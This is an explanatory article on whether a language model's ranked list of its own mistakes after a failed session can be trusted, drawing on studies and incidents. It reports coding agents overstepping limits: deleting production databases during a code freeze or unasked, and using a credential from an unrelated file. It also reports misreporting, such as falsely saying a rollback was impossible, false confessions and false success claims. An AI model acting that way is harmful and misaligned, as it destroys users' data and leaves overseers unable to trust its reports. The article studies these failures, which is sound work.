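# Asking a language model to rank its own mistakes after a failure: how far the answer can be trusted

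## What a user gets when asking a model to list its mistakes

In a session, a user gives a task to a chatbot or AI agent built on a large language model. A chatbot writes replies, while an agent, which is a model connected to tools, can also edit files, run commands and read the results. When a session fails, users often ask the same model, in the same conversation, what it did wrong. Its answer is a mistake list. Anyone can also reconstruct what happened from the session record, which is the stored sequence of messages, actions and tool results.

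Suppose a coding agent has spent an hour repairing a program that imports supplier invoices, and the import still fails. The user types "list your mistakes in this session, worst first". An invented but fairly typical answer might run:

> 1. In my second edit I switched the date parser to day-first order, which is wrong for these suppliers. This is the main reason the import still fails. I was too focused on getting the first test to pass.
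> 2. I told you that all tests passed when I had run only the parser tests.
> 3. I never asked whether older invoices had to keep working.

Item 1 reads like a single statement from somebody who was there. It actually makes four claims, and they need quite different evidence.

One claim in a listed mistake is that an error occurred. Someone can check this by looking at the dates in the supplier files. If the suppliers write the day first, the edit was right and the item is a false admission, a listed mistake that did not happen. Detection means only recognising that an error occurred.

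The item also places the error at a particular step, the second edit. Identifying the step is called localisation, and it can be harder than it looks. For example, the agent may have misread a column header ten messages earlier, which then led to the bad edit. The record usually contains enough evidence to argue for a particular step, but two careful readers may still disagree about where the error began.

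Reading the record is not enough to check the claim that the date parser is "the main reason the import still fails". The import might also fail on the currency field, in which case it would have failed even with a perfect date parser. The user needs to compare the session with one in which that step went differently. A replay makes this possible by restoring the state before the step, changing the step, and letting the agent continue. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and a list can be accurate in every line without containing a decisive mistake.

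Finally, "too focused on getting the first test to pass" is a claim about why the model did it, which the messages and commands don't settle. If the system saved the reasoning the model wrote before the edit, that is some evidence, but it may not fully explain the action.

Item 2 is much easier to check, because searching the record for the test command settles it in a minute. Item 3 depends on what the user originally asked for. Checking these three items won't reveal a fourth mistake that the model left out. Finding such omissions takes an independent review, which is an account of the same session by a person or model that did not do the work and has not seen the list. Before any of this, the user should run an outcome check, which is a test of the final result that does not rely on the model's word. In this case, the user would run the import on real invoices. Otherwise the user can't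 be certain that the session failed in the way the list implies.

### What the model has in front of it

When the user asks for the list, the software sends the model the conversation so far along with the new question, and the model generates a continuation. The text the model can draw on is its context. An agent's context normally includes the commands it ran and their output, so the agent can look up that it ran only the parser tests. Most of the value of mistake lists probably comes from being able to check this record.

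However, the context may not include the model's earlier reasoning. Many current models write intermediate reasoning before they reply or act, and whether they can reread it later depends on the product. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes a conversation in which inputs and outputs carry over from one turn to the next but the reasoning does not. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a setting that lets some models carry reasoning forward from earlier turns. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context by default on some models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models. Asked the same question, one model may be able to reread what it wrote before an edit, while another has only the edit and must reconstruct a reason for it, and their answers could look exactly alike.

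According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking models*, the API hides the reasoning text by default on Claude 5 and later models. The reason a model gives for a mistake could therefore be based on real earlier text that the user can't check it against.

A long session can also leave gaps in the list. Context has a size limit, and developers can shorten a conversation to stay within it. OpenAI's *Compact a response* documents a command for this. A model that answers from the shortened version can't reliably list an error that was removed, and it may repeat the summary's mistaken description of another. Some facts were never in the context, such as what a password gives access to or the contents of a manual the agent didn't open.

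The model also has no readable record of which parts of its computation led it to choose each word. *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, a One Useful Thing post from the early ChatGPT and Bing period, describes asking a chatbot to assign chess ratings to fantasy characters and then to explain them. The explanations were plausible, but the post argues that they had no connection with whatever had generated the numbers, and concludes that asking a model to explain itself guarantees a lie. That conclusion is too strong for one example, particularly since the post was written without access to the underlying process either. Models that can reread their own reasoning are also in a somewhat different position from that chatbot. Research on introspection tests how much models can report about their internal states, but a fluent explanation alone is not evidence that a model has access to them.

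Training also teaches models to apologise. Santa Clara University's *Certainly, here is a blog post* quotes OpenAI's launch text for ChatGPT, which includes the ability to "admit its mistakes" among the selling points. Admitting a mistake when a user objects is usually useful, but a model with this habit can apologise whether or not the objection is correct, so a contrite tone is little evidence that the model was wrong.

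### The Replit database

In a well-known case from July 2025, a coding agent made both a true admission and a false statement. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses, was using Replit's coding agent to build an app by "vibe coding", which means describing the software in ordinary language and letting the agent write it. The agent deleted the production database, which held the live data, during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports that the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles after eleven warnings in capital letters.

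TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes the agent's admission, "I made a catastrophic error in judgment". Lemkin then asked the agent for something close to a ranked list of its mistakes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reported that he had it rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. It gave itself 95, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

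The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes him recovering the data manually, while The Register quotes his post saying "the rollback did work". He could have found this out without the agent, because Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025).

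Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. If he is right, the agent could read about the deletion in its context because it had happened during the session, but the page about the rollback feature was not there, and the model generated something plausible instead. Lemkin could not have told from the tone of the two statements which one to believe. If the agent assumed that the data was gone for good when it gave the rating of 95, it was rating a loss that had not happened.

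The agent also gave a reason for the deletion, saying it had "panicked". SaaStr's account of the incident repeats this, in quotation marks, as part of its explanation, although nobody has produced evidence for it beyond the agent's own words. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell which step first went wrong or how far his questions shaped the confession.

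### Whether asking is itself a mistake

In August 2025 Benj Edwards argued in Ars Technica that it is a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes. The Replit case shows why someone would think so. Asking "Why did you do that?" assumes that the model remembers doing it, but the model has only its context and its training. These often lack good information about what the product around it can do, and they contain no record of why it chose one action over another. The model will still answer, and the user will probably take the answer as a first-hand account.

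This argument seems right for claims about capabilities, where the remedy is to try the feature or read the manual. It is nearly as strong for claims about inner reasons, though less so when the model's earlier reasoning is still in its context. It is much weaker for claims about events. A statement like "I had run only the parser tests" can be true, useful and easy to check even if the model that wrote it has no insight into itself, just as a search engine can help people find things in long documents without such insight.

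In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, posted the agent's written admission on X, where it drew more than 6.8 million views within days (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Live Science took its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from the agent's text.

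The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system meant for testing, it found a credential that did not match. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took about nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a long answer, much of which appears in Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'*. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without verifying this or reading Railway's documentation, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

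Crane presented this as the agent going on the record. *Empty Pockets*, a column on software disasters in The Daily WTF, flatly rejects that reading. It argues that a model can name the rules it broke because they are in its context window, and that with the right prompt it would confess to killing John F. Kennedy. The Kennedy example is a fair warning about false admissions. But if the rules and the commands are both in the context, a model can compare them and a reader can repeat the comparison. The reader can check the session record to see whether the agent sent a delete command, whether the user had requested one and whether the agent had opened the documentation.

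Other parts of the admission hold up less well. After quoting an instruction never to guess, the agent cited a rule against destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code. The rule as worded did not cover the deletion, which was a request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The agent applied the rule anyway, calling the deletion far worse than the git commands the rule names. That's a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but "I violated every principle I was given" goes well beyond it, and nobody could confirm that without the complete set of instructions.

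The agent's statement "I guessed" is harder to assess. Opus 4.6 is among the models whose earlier reasoning Anthropic now keeps in context by default, so the agent may have been able to see what it was thinking at the time. But Cursor may manage the context differently, and the quoted passages don't show whether the agent had access to that reasoning. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was recovered.

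Others did establish some facts about the systems the agent was using. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway is not neutral, but much of what it reported counts against it. The agent had found an access token, a kind of stored password, on the user's machine, and the token gave access to the whole account. Railway conceded that its process for creating tokens had not made the options for narrower access obvious. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older API route that deleted volumes immediately. The backups had looked lost, but Railway kept further copies offsite. Leib reports that Railway's chief executive told ABC News his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane.

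None of this is in the passages of the admission that the press quoted. The agent can hardly be blamed for most of these omissions, since it could not see Railway's offsite storage or that the API lacked an undo period. The exception is the token, which Crane says the agent took from a file unrelated to its task, where PocketOS kept it for managing web domains. The agent did this itself, and the action would appear in its own record. It is arguably a worse lapse than not reading a manual.

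The admission is also a poor guide to how much each mistake contributed. A 48-hour delay on the API would have made the same wrong guess reversible. A narrower token might not have helped. The Daily WTF columnist went through Railway's process for creating one and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within a single environment, including deleting production volumes. A user who treated the agent's list as the causes of the failure would probably have rewritten the agent's instructions and left the token where it was.

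## Choosing whom to ask: the same session, a new session or another model

Lemkin and Crane both questioned the agent in the session that had gone wrong. They could also have pasted the session record into a new conversation with the same model, or given it to a different model.

The same session keeps the original context, including details a user wouldn't think to copy. But that context also includes the model's plan, its assumptions and its assurances that the work was going well, all of which can influence what it writes next. In a new session, the model reads the record in the user's message, as it would anyone else's work, though it has only what the user pasted. A different model may notice an error that the first one would repeat, but it may also be worse at the task.

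No large study seems to have compared these options for ranking mistakes after a failed session. In the closest experiments, models rate finished work, find errors that researchers planted, or correct a draft, so the numbers apply only roughly here.

### What the session itself adds

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models write patches (proposed code changes) for real software issues and then rate how correct the patches were. Sometimes the model rated a patch in the conversation where it had written it, and sometimes in a new conversation where the user's message contained the same patch. A test suite determined which patches worked.

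When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it would score a working patch above a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it gave the rating in the next turn of the original conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Its scores also rose in these two cases, mostly for broken patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches, the figure stayed at 99% however the conversation was arranged, so the layout of the prompt can't fully explain GPT-5's decline.

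That is real leniency, but 92% is still pretty good. The models also weren't told whether the patch had failed. A user who asks for a list of mistakes usually says that something went wrong, which may lead the model to report too many mistakes instead. Khullar and colleagues did not test this effect, or sessions with many turns.

A long session can also narrow what the model looks at. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-6.1 Sol had spent 8.2 hours building a program to match an existing one. In the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the existing program concerned syntax highlighting, the colouring of code on screen, although only one of the 173 failing tests did. Two new sessions that started from the same code compared 37 and 22 features, against 6 for the old session, and soon passed more tests. This was a single resumed run, and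 on two other programs in the paper the old session kept improving. But if a session like this one were asked to rank its mistakes, it might list mainly highlighting mistakes.

The most direct comparison of old and new sessions found little difference between them. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The model found 28.3% of the errors in the session that held the production history and 27.1% in a new session given only the finished piece. The new session produced fewer false findings, but its score on a measure that counts both missed errors and false findings was only slightly higher, at 28.6 against 27.1, a difference well within chance.

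A second review in the old session, with the first one still in view, did clearly worse, scoring 21.7. So a user who already has one list and wants another look is probably better off opening a new session than asking "anything else?". Language may account for part of the gap, though, because the old-session reviews were in Korean and the new-session ones in English. Song originally claimed that a new session also clearly beat a single review in the old one, but withdrew the claim after finding that he couldn't verify the records of one run.

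Either way, the model missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Changing the session doesn't fix that.

### Who appears to have written the mistake

Chat software labels each message with a role, such as user, assistant or tool, and the model receives these labels with the text. When a user moves a record to a new session, the model's earlier words stay the same but get a different role label. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this change matters.

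The researchers took a model's correct reasoning on a problem and inserted a wrong claim, for example that 5 × 16 = 96. They let the model continue for two turns and kept only the problems where it did not object. Then they asked it to audit its reasoning. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's own thoughts. In the other conditions, the software also repeated it verbatim as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in a memory block supplied by the system. A separate model judged whether the answer explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

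The experiment covered nine models in twelve combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. These are some of the results, with the share of answers that named the planted error:

| Model and task | Only in its own thoughts | Repeated as a user message | Repeated as a memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 70% |
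| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning, maths | 53% | 50% | 83% |

At least one change of role produced a significant increase in ten of the twelve combinations. Some of this increase might come from repeating the claim, which draws attention to it whoever appears to have written it. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 72B. Repeating the claim inside the model's own thoughts raised the rate by only 7 points, which could have been chance. Setting it apart with neutral markers raised the rate from 17% to as much as 40%, and putting it in the memory block raised it to 70%. So part of the gain comes from making the claim stand out, and a larger part from the change of role.

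The final answers barely improved. The models often reached the right value anyway, without mentioning the wrong one. That omission matters to someone who has asked for a list of mistakes, though not to someone who only wants the sum.

Pasting a failed session into a new chat is unlikely to produce gains this large. Chen and colleagues already knew which claim was wrong and showed it to the model separately, while a user pastes hundreds of claims without knowing which one matters. They also selected problems on which the model had already let the error pass.

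Planted errors may be unusually easy to catch, too. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) ran a similar test on 14 open models without extended reasoning. On average, they reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the planted error was in their own reply than when it was in the user's message. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. But when the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they didn't know enough to catch the rest. These low rates are probably the better guide to what a new session adds for ordinary mistakes.

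The role effect may also be shrinking. Tsui attributes the effect to training examples that rarely show a model correcting itself. Examples generated by reasoning models contain many more corrections. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 named the planted error every time, wherever it appeared. But Khullar and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce its leniency in rating the security risks of code.

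Studies differ on how much it matters whether the user tells the new session who did the work. Khullar and colleagues found that it made little difference, typically less than half a point out of 10. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a consistent effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models rate sets of story ingredients, such as events and settings, that models had picked from a fixed list. Without labels, the models did not favour their own picks once the analysis allowed for quality and for how strict each judge was. Labelling a set "your own selection" instead of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

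These findings differ less than they seem to, because both shifts are small. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. It makes sense to leave authorship out of the request. Claiming that somebody else did the work might make the review harsher, but not necessarily more accurate.

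### Overconfidence survives a new session

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance that a coding task would succeed. The 100 tasks were difficult, with solutions averaging 107 lines across about four files. The agents making the estimates were separate from the agent that did the work but ran on the same model, so the study tests the new-session option.

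Before the task, the estimating agent could read the code but not change or run it. During the task, it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In another condition, the prompt told the agent to look for bugs before estimating.

| Model | Tasks actually solved | Estimate before | Three-quarters through | Estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
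| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates after the task were 34 to 55 points too high. They also barely separated good patches from bad ones. Given one of each, the agents would have rated the good one higher 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confidence usually fell during the task, but by about the same amount whether the task succeeded or failed, so a drop in confidence partway through is a weak warning of failure.

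This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect ratings that Khullar and colleagues got from GPT-5 in new conversations. The models, prompts and tasks all differed, and the harder tasks may explain much of the gap. In any case, the user should rely on the outcome check, not a new session, to decide whether the work failed. If the user skips that check, a new session's report of no serious mistakes is very weak evidence that the work succeeded.

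Kaddour and colleagues also used 25 tasks to check whether favouritism explained the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's patches 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT solved more tasks overall, so both models may have rated its patches higher partly because they were better. Both models were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own.

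### When another model helps

Some of what looks like favouritism is a judge's inability to tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adjusts for this by comparing each judge with stand-ins of similar ability. The adjustment removed nearly all of the measured self-preference on a set of maths problems, but most of the 11 models still favoured themselves on a multiple-choice knowledge test. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, on medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own, so a user who wants an independent second opinion would do better to ask a different developer's model.

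The choice of reviewing model matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer received the problem and the draft in a new prompt, could not run the code, and returned a final program.

GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of the problems alone. Reviewing its own drafts raised this to 84.5%, and Claude's review raised it to 89.7%. Claude solved 91.4% alone, and reviewing its own drafts did not change that rate. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 programs but broke 13 that had worked, which lowered the rate to 82.8%.

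A reviewer that breaks working code makes an error similar to a writer's false admission of a mistake. The numbers don't transfer directly, because a reviewer that is good at these problems can ignore the draft and write its own solution. Claude may have done this, since it scored 89.7% as a reviewer and 91.4% as a writer. But the result does show that a different model isn't always better. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports more favourable results for outside reviewers, finding that checks by a model of another family are often more useful than self-checks, particularly when the checker is strong. Even then, an outside reviewer can wrongly accept failed work, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that this happens more often when the agent is more capable.

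### When to ask

The user should save the session record before asking anything. An agent asked about its mistakes may start fixing them and overwrite the files that show what happened. The extra exchange may also make the software shorten a long conversation.

If possible, the user should question the original session before the software shortens the conversation, although none of these experiments measured how much shortening damages a mistake list. If the software has already shortened it, a new session with the saved record may have more of the evidence than the old one.

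The independent review should come before anyone reads the mistake list. A reviewer who has seen the list is likely to check only its items and miss what it omits. A user who has read it may unknowingly paste only the parts of the record that it mentions. The user can still ask for the list early and leave it unread until the review is finished.

### A short procedure

For a user with only a chat window:

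1. Save the conversation and any files it produced, then run the outcome check.
2. If the full conversation is still in context, ask for the mistake list there. Copy it somewhere without reading it.
3. Open a new chat with any memory feature turned off. Paste the original task and the saved record, leaving out the mistake list and any mention of who did the work, and ask what went wrong. Use a model from another developer if it is at least as good at this kind of task. Otherwise use the same model.
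4. Read both answers and settle any disagreement from the record.

If there is time for only one question, it is reasonable to ask it in the original session, since nothing has to be copied and Song found no reliable advantage in using a new one. If the original session has already produced a list, the next question should go to a new session.

A team with logs should save the full log and the state of the files as they were when the session ended, then ask for the mistake list in a copy of the session that can read but not edit or run anything. Meanwhile, a new session of the same model and a strong model from another developer can each review the original log, without seeing each other's answers or the list. If the team can run only one of these reviews, it should choose the model that has done better on the team's own past tasks, even if that model is the one that just failed.

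## Wording the request so that it does not invite invented mistakes

Whichever session the user asks, the wording of the request can itself add items to the list. After the failed invoice import, an annoyed user might write:

> The import is STILL broken. List your ten worst mistakes in this session and explain why you made each one.

This request assumes the agent made mistakes, sets a quota of ten, shows the user's anger and leaves "worst" undefined. No controlled study seems to have varied these features in requests for a mistake list after a failed session, but researchers have tested most of them separately in proofreading, code review and question answering.

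### Admitting to things that never happened

On her blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane describes telling ChatGPT that it had urged her startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and that the board now wanted an explanation and a formal apology. This was a new conversation, and ChatGPT had given no such advice. It apologised anyway, saying it had relied too much on "superficial traits" and not enough on executive competence.

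Shane also complained that ChatGPT had told her to plant radishes too late in the season, which it hadn't. ChatGPT apologised for this too and said it had used timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, a reason that sounds sensible enough not to make a gardener suspicious. This is better evidence than the giraffe, which might show only that ChatGPT will join in a joke.

Shane's examples are a good reason not to ask a model about a conversation it can no longer reread, such as yesterday's. Her conclusion that chatbots' apologies and self-reflection are meaningless is too strong for a session the model can still reread.

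Models also let false assumptions pass in ordinary questions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and tested models with questions that assumed each claim with increasing force, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With reasoning switched on, the six models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% under the strongest wording. These questions depended on facts about the world, which a model has to recall. It may do better with facts about a session that it can reread.

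Some models confess much more readily than others. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as deliberately making up citations or promoting itself. It confessed to each trait on 7 or 8 of 40 questions. Two newer Qwen models confessed to each on at most 1 of 40. The questions were about general habits rather than events in a session, but the gap suggests that false admissions are not inevitable.

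### Saying that there are mistakes, and how many

The closest comparison of "list your mistakes" with "did you make any?" comes from a study of proofreading. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had marked three to seven errors in each passage. One prompt asked whether the text had any grammatical errors and, if it did, asked the model to list them. Another said the text contained errors and asked the model to find them all.

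That change made little difference. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each listed about 0.6 more errors per passage, and the other four models showed no significant change. However, every passage contained errors, so the experiment can't show what happens when the request wrongly assumes there are some. Even with the neutral question, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 more errors per passage than the annotator had marked, although some of these may be real errors that the annotator let pass.

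Stating a number had a much larger effect. Yang told the models that a passage contained a specific number of errors, either two more or two fewer than the annotator had marked. The GPT and Claude models listed 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher number, close to the full difference of four. The two Gemini models listed about the same number either way, but they reported too few errors whatever the prompt.

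In one passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when Yang asked neutrally. Told that there were six errors, it listed "theirselves" again and added five false findings: four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks and a complaint about an article. The stated number made the list longer but didn't help GPT-4o find any of the other three real errors.

Even giving the models the correct number of mistakes helped little. Their lists came much closer in length to the annotator's count, but when they also had to correct the text, their corrections were barely more accurate. *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?* (2026) similarly reports that, on a medical task, asking for 20 to 30 side effects instead of leaving the length open lowered the share of correct items in every model, by between 9 and 52 percentage points. The longer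 lists did not reliably include more of the real side effects.

If the request understates the number of errors, the model leaves some out. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors in one passage when asked the neutral question, but only two when Yang said there were two, although the annotator had marked four. But understating the count also raised all six models' scores on a rough measure that penalises false findings more than missed ones. So a user who only has time to check three items could reasonably ask for "at most three", accepting that the list will be incomplete. Yang tested exact numbers, not upper limits, so the idea that a limit would work the same way is an inference.

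### Asking for explanations and fixes

Requiring a model to justify each mistake it reports often doesn't make it more careful, as Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They gave five models programming tasks, each with a correct or faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a fix whenever the answer was no.

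These are the shares of correct programs that each model wrongly rejected on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks:

| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

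Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. Asking for a fix as well made all five models reject correct code more often than the yes-or-no prompt did, on HumanEval and on two other sets of tasks. With the longer prompts, most models also accepted less of the faulty code. GPT-4o, for example, went from accepting 2.4% of faulty HumanEval programs to none. The extra false rejections might be worthwhile for someone about to release software, but a list full of invented faults is a real problem for someone trying to learn from a failed session.

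Jin and Chen also sorted the models' reasons for rejecting correct code. In 48% of cases, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an example to demonstrate the fault. In another 14%, it was failure to meet a requirement that was not in the task. Another 25% involved misread requirements or mistaken claims about boundary cases, such as whether a loop runs once too often. Complaints about style were rare, so an invented fault is likely to look serious.

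One possible remedy is to have the model restate the requirements before it judges the work. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models invented fewer faults when they listed what the code was supposed to do and checked it against each point before giving a verdict. The same approach makes sense for a mistake list, because a user can quickly see whether the model has added an instruction that nobody gave.

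### Anger and repeated questions

An angry message usually signals to the model which answer the user expects. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models with different degrees of force, such as a mild "I don't think that's quite right" and a strong "That's completely false". Across all degrees of force, the models explicitly apologised in 33% of their replies.

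However, 59% of those apologies came in replies that kept the original claim. A model that writes "I'm sorry, you're right to be frustrated" may not be admitting any mistake, so a user who treats every apology as an admission will count too many admissions.

The researchers left out insults, so their result concerns disagreement more than anger. The little evidence on emotion itself is mixed. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), the answers of eight voice models did not get worse when users worded their questions with frustration, though the experiment did not ask the models to admit anything. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), an emotional appeal made one very small model abandon correct answers more often than a plain "Are you sure?" did, and made another abandon them less often.

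Telling the model that it is wrong has a clearer effect. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false. A user who writes "you obviously broke the date parser" probably runs a greater risk of getting an invented mistake than one who only swears.

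Part of this behaviour comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared versions of open models saved at different points in training. Assistant training made the models more likely to give up correct answers when asked only "Are you sure?", and the effect was already present after training on example conversations. Even on the fifth of questions where the models were most certain, the finished versions gave up between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

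Repeated self-criticism can do similar damage. Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025) describes a test in which two models criticised and revised their own answers to 50 visual puzzles five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 98.1% to 56.9% on tasks it had started out doing well, though it rose from 0% to 60% on tasks it had failed completely. Snorkel AI says that the model invented faults in its correct answers, such as a two-pixel discrepancy that did not exist.

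Snorkel AI, which sells data for training AI, ran this small test on an older model. The rise to 60% came from three improved tasks, which implies only about five hard tasks. Snorkel AI also grouped the tasks by their starting scores, so the easy ones had almost no room to improve and the hard ones could not get worse. It is therefore unsurprising that scores rose on the hard tasks and fell on the easy ones, though a fall of 41 points is still large.

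*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives a better account of when a challenge helps. Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Suppose a model first gets a share *a* of its answers right, then corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers after the challenge and abandons a share *k* of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, so the challenge helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*).

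When challenged and given room for a full reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers on a general knowledge test and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. At those rates, the challenge would raise its accuracy as long as it started with less than about 76% of its answers right. It started with 66%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When Lee limited the reply to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and the gain disappeared. Asking for a one-line answer may therefore prevent the model from finding real mistakes.

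The rule is less encouraging for a long session, in which most steps are usually right. If five of 100 steps were wrong and a model reconsidered every step at Qwen3-4B's rates, it would withdraw about two of the wrong steps and about 13 of the right ones. Lee did not test sessions, and a stronger model should do better, but when nearly every step is correct, even a low rate of false admissions per step can produce a list of mostly false admissions.

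Other researchers got worse results from challenges. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. Lee's results depend heavily on reply length, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Required fields in a failure report

Besides admitting too much, a model can claim that failed work succeeded, which would leave a mistake off its list. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fixed answer format prevents such false claims.

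The researchers wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed. In each one, a web page would not load, an attachment was missing, a program crashed, the agent lacked permission, or the data was out of date. The model saw the user's request and the failure message, and had to write a reply. A fifth of the tasks had neutral wording. In the others, the user mentioned the expected answer, stressed urgency, forced a choice between options, or asked the model to conceal the failure.

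Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, producing 3,600 replies. The baseline set asked for an accurate and helpful response. The transparency set added that the model must not claim to have seen or verified anything it had not, and must disclose the limitation. The third set, called an evidence contract, required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. Human annotators marked each reply for false success, meaning an unsupported claim that an action, check or task had succeeded.

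| Model | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

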